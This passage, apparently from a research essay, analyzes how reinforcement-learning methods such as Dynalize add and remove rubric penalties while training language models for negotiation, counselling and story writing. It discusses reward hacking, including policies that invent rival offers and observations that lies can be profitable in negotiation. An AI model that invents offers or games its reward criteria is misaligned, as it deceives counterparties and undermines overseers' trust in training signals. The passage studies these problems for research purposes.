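Counselling and story writing differ from negotiation because a counsellor doesn't gain when the patient loses, and neither task has an agreed price that a program can check. But the basic procedure could work with any reward, including a surplus formula, and it should be good at finding verbal habits. For example, a language model reading 32 negotiations would almost certainly notice the code that leaked into the messages of Tabacof and Joglekar's 2.3B seller.

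The same seller also repeated one refusal through all twelve rounds of its failed negotiations. Dynalize would be less likely to catch this, because its prompt requires every penalty to be decidable from a single reply, and any one of those refusals could be good bargaining. Baldo and colleagues' rule makes sense for their task because it keeps the judge's decisions simple, but it excludes penalties for stalling, reopening settled terms and other strategies that take several turns.

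Researchers could drop the rule and let both models read whole negotiations. The 32 samples would then contain up to 768 messages for twelve-round negotiations, but describing the fault is the harder problem. "Opens with 'Okay'" is easy to check, but "holds out for too long" depends on whether the seller would eventually have given in, which the transcript may not show. To write a precise penalty, the language model would have to work out when holding out stops helping, which is what the policy is supposed to learn.

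Rare tricks are another weak point. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can respond only to behavior that already appears in the policy's responses. Because a flaw must appear in at least two of the 16 sampled groups, it also has to be fairly common. If responses show a habit independently of one another, the chance that a sample meets this requirement is about:

| Share of responses with the habit | Chance that it appears in at least two groups |
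|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 20% | 99% |

Even then, the language model has to detect it. The delay does little harm for "Okay", because the word is only a problem when most replies begin with it. Inventing a rival offer is unacceptable even in 1% of negotiations, so the reward should include a penalty for it before training starts.

### The cost of a moving objective

When a new penalty takes effect, the average reward can change even if the policy hasn't. If 60% of replies open with "Okay", penalizing that opening immediately lowers the average by 0.3. This makes the reward curve hard to interpret, so researchers need to record the original score, the penalties and an outside measure separately. GRPO still works after such a change as long as it scores every response in a group with the same penalties. Methods that learn to predict rewards from logged conversations, such as Iterative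 Policy Optimization, would have to rescore their logs to avoid learning from an outdated objective.

Removing a penalty is also risky, because the reward model may still reward the behavior it penalized. In story writing, Dynalize introduced a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to introduce it again at step 45.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) uses a different rule in training a model to write research reports. Its system adds criteria during training, including negative ones for reward hacking, and removes any criterion on which all responses in a group score the same. Average performance was up to 2 points lower without the evolving criteria. Removing a criterion that scores all responses the same saves computation without changing that update. But if 99% of responses share a habit, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain only responses with that habit, and a penalty for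 it would be removed. Dynalize keeps the penalty, so it can reward the first response that breaks the habit.

Other methods restrict what a revision may change. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) keeps the criteria fixed within each stage of training. Between stages, a language model may clarify a criterion's wording but not change what it requires, and the new wording must improve agreement with reference judgments on separate cases. Fan and Yoon worry that criteria revised using the policy's responses will drift towards whatever the policy already does. Dynalize has the opposite risk because it looks for patterns in successful responses and forbids them.

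### When a penalty forbids a good tactic

Several of Baldo and colleagues' counselling penalties would be harmful in a negotiation. One forbids offering the other person a choice between two options, but a lamp buyer who offers $36 with collection today or $38 with delivery learns from the answer which terms matter to the seller. Another forbids long restatements, but repeating all the terms before closing can prevent a misunderstanding. Dynalize would write new penalties for a new task, so it wouldn't necessarily produce these two. However, it would still look for faults in the highest-scoring replies, which also contain the best tactics, so it could penalize those tactics by mistake.

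Suppose the reward is the lamp buyer's share of the surplus, and the language model classifies very low opening offers as a manipulative habit. At the weight used in counselling, one penalty lowers the reward as much as losing $10 of the $20 surplus.

| Buyer's opening | Final price | Surplus share | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | $34 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | $40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

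Training would now favor the worse deal. An automatically written penalty can therefore build in assumptions about good strategy that nobody chose. Tabacof and Joglekar avoided this risk by not scoring individual turns.

Testing a penalty before it takes effect would help, but the test has to measure the right thing. *HarnessRL* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed set of criteria ranked 19.8% of response pairs in the wrong order, according to a stronger judge. Its system revises criteria during training and tests each revision on the current policy before using it. A revision can replace a criterion that rewards superficial features only if it lowers the group's average score by a limited amount and still distinguishes between responses. The penalty on low openings could pass that test because it lowers some scores and leaves others unchanged.

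In an environment with stated utility, researchers can directly measure how a suspected tactic affects surplus by simulating the rest of the negotiation with and without it and comparing the averages. If the low opening earns the buyer more, they should reject the penalty unless the client objects to the tactic itself. A penalty for lying will often fail this test too, because lies can be profitable. The client then has to decide whether to accept a lower surplus in exchange for honesty.
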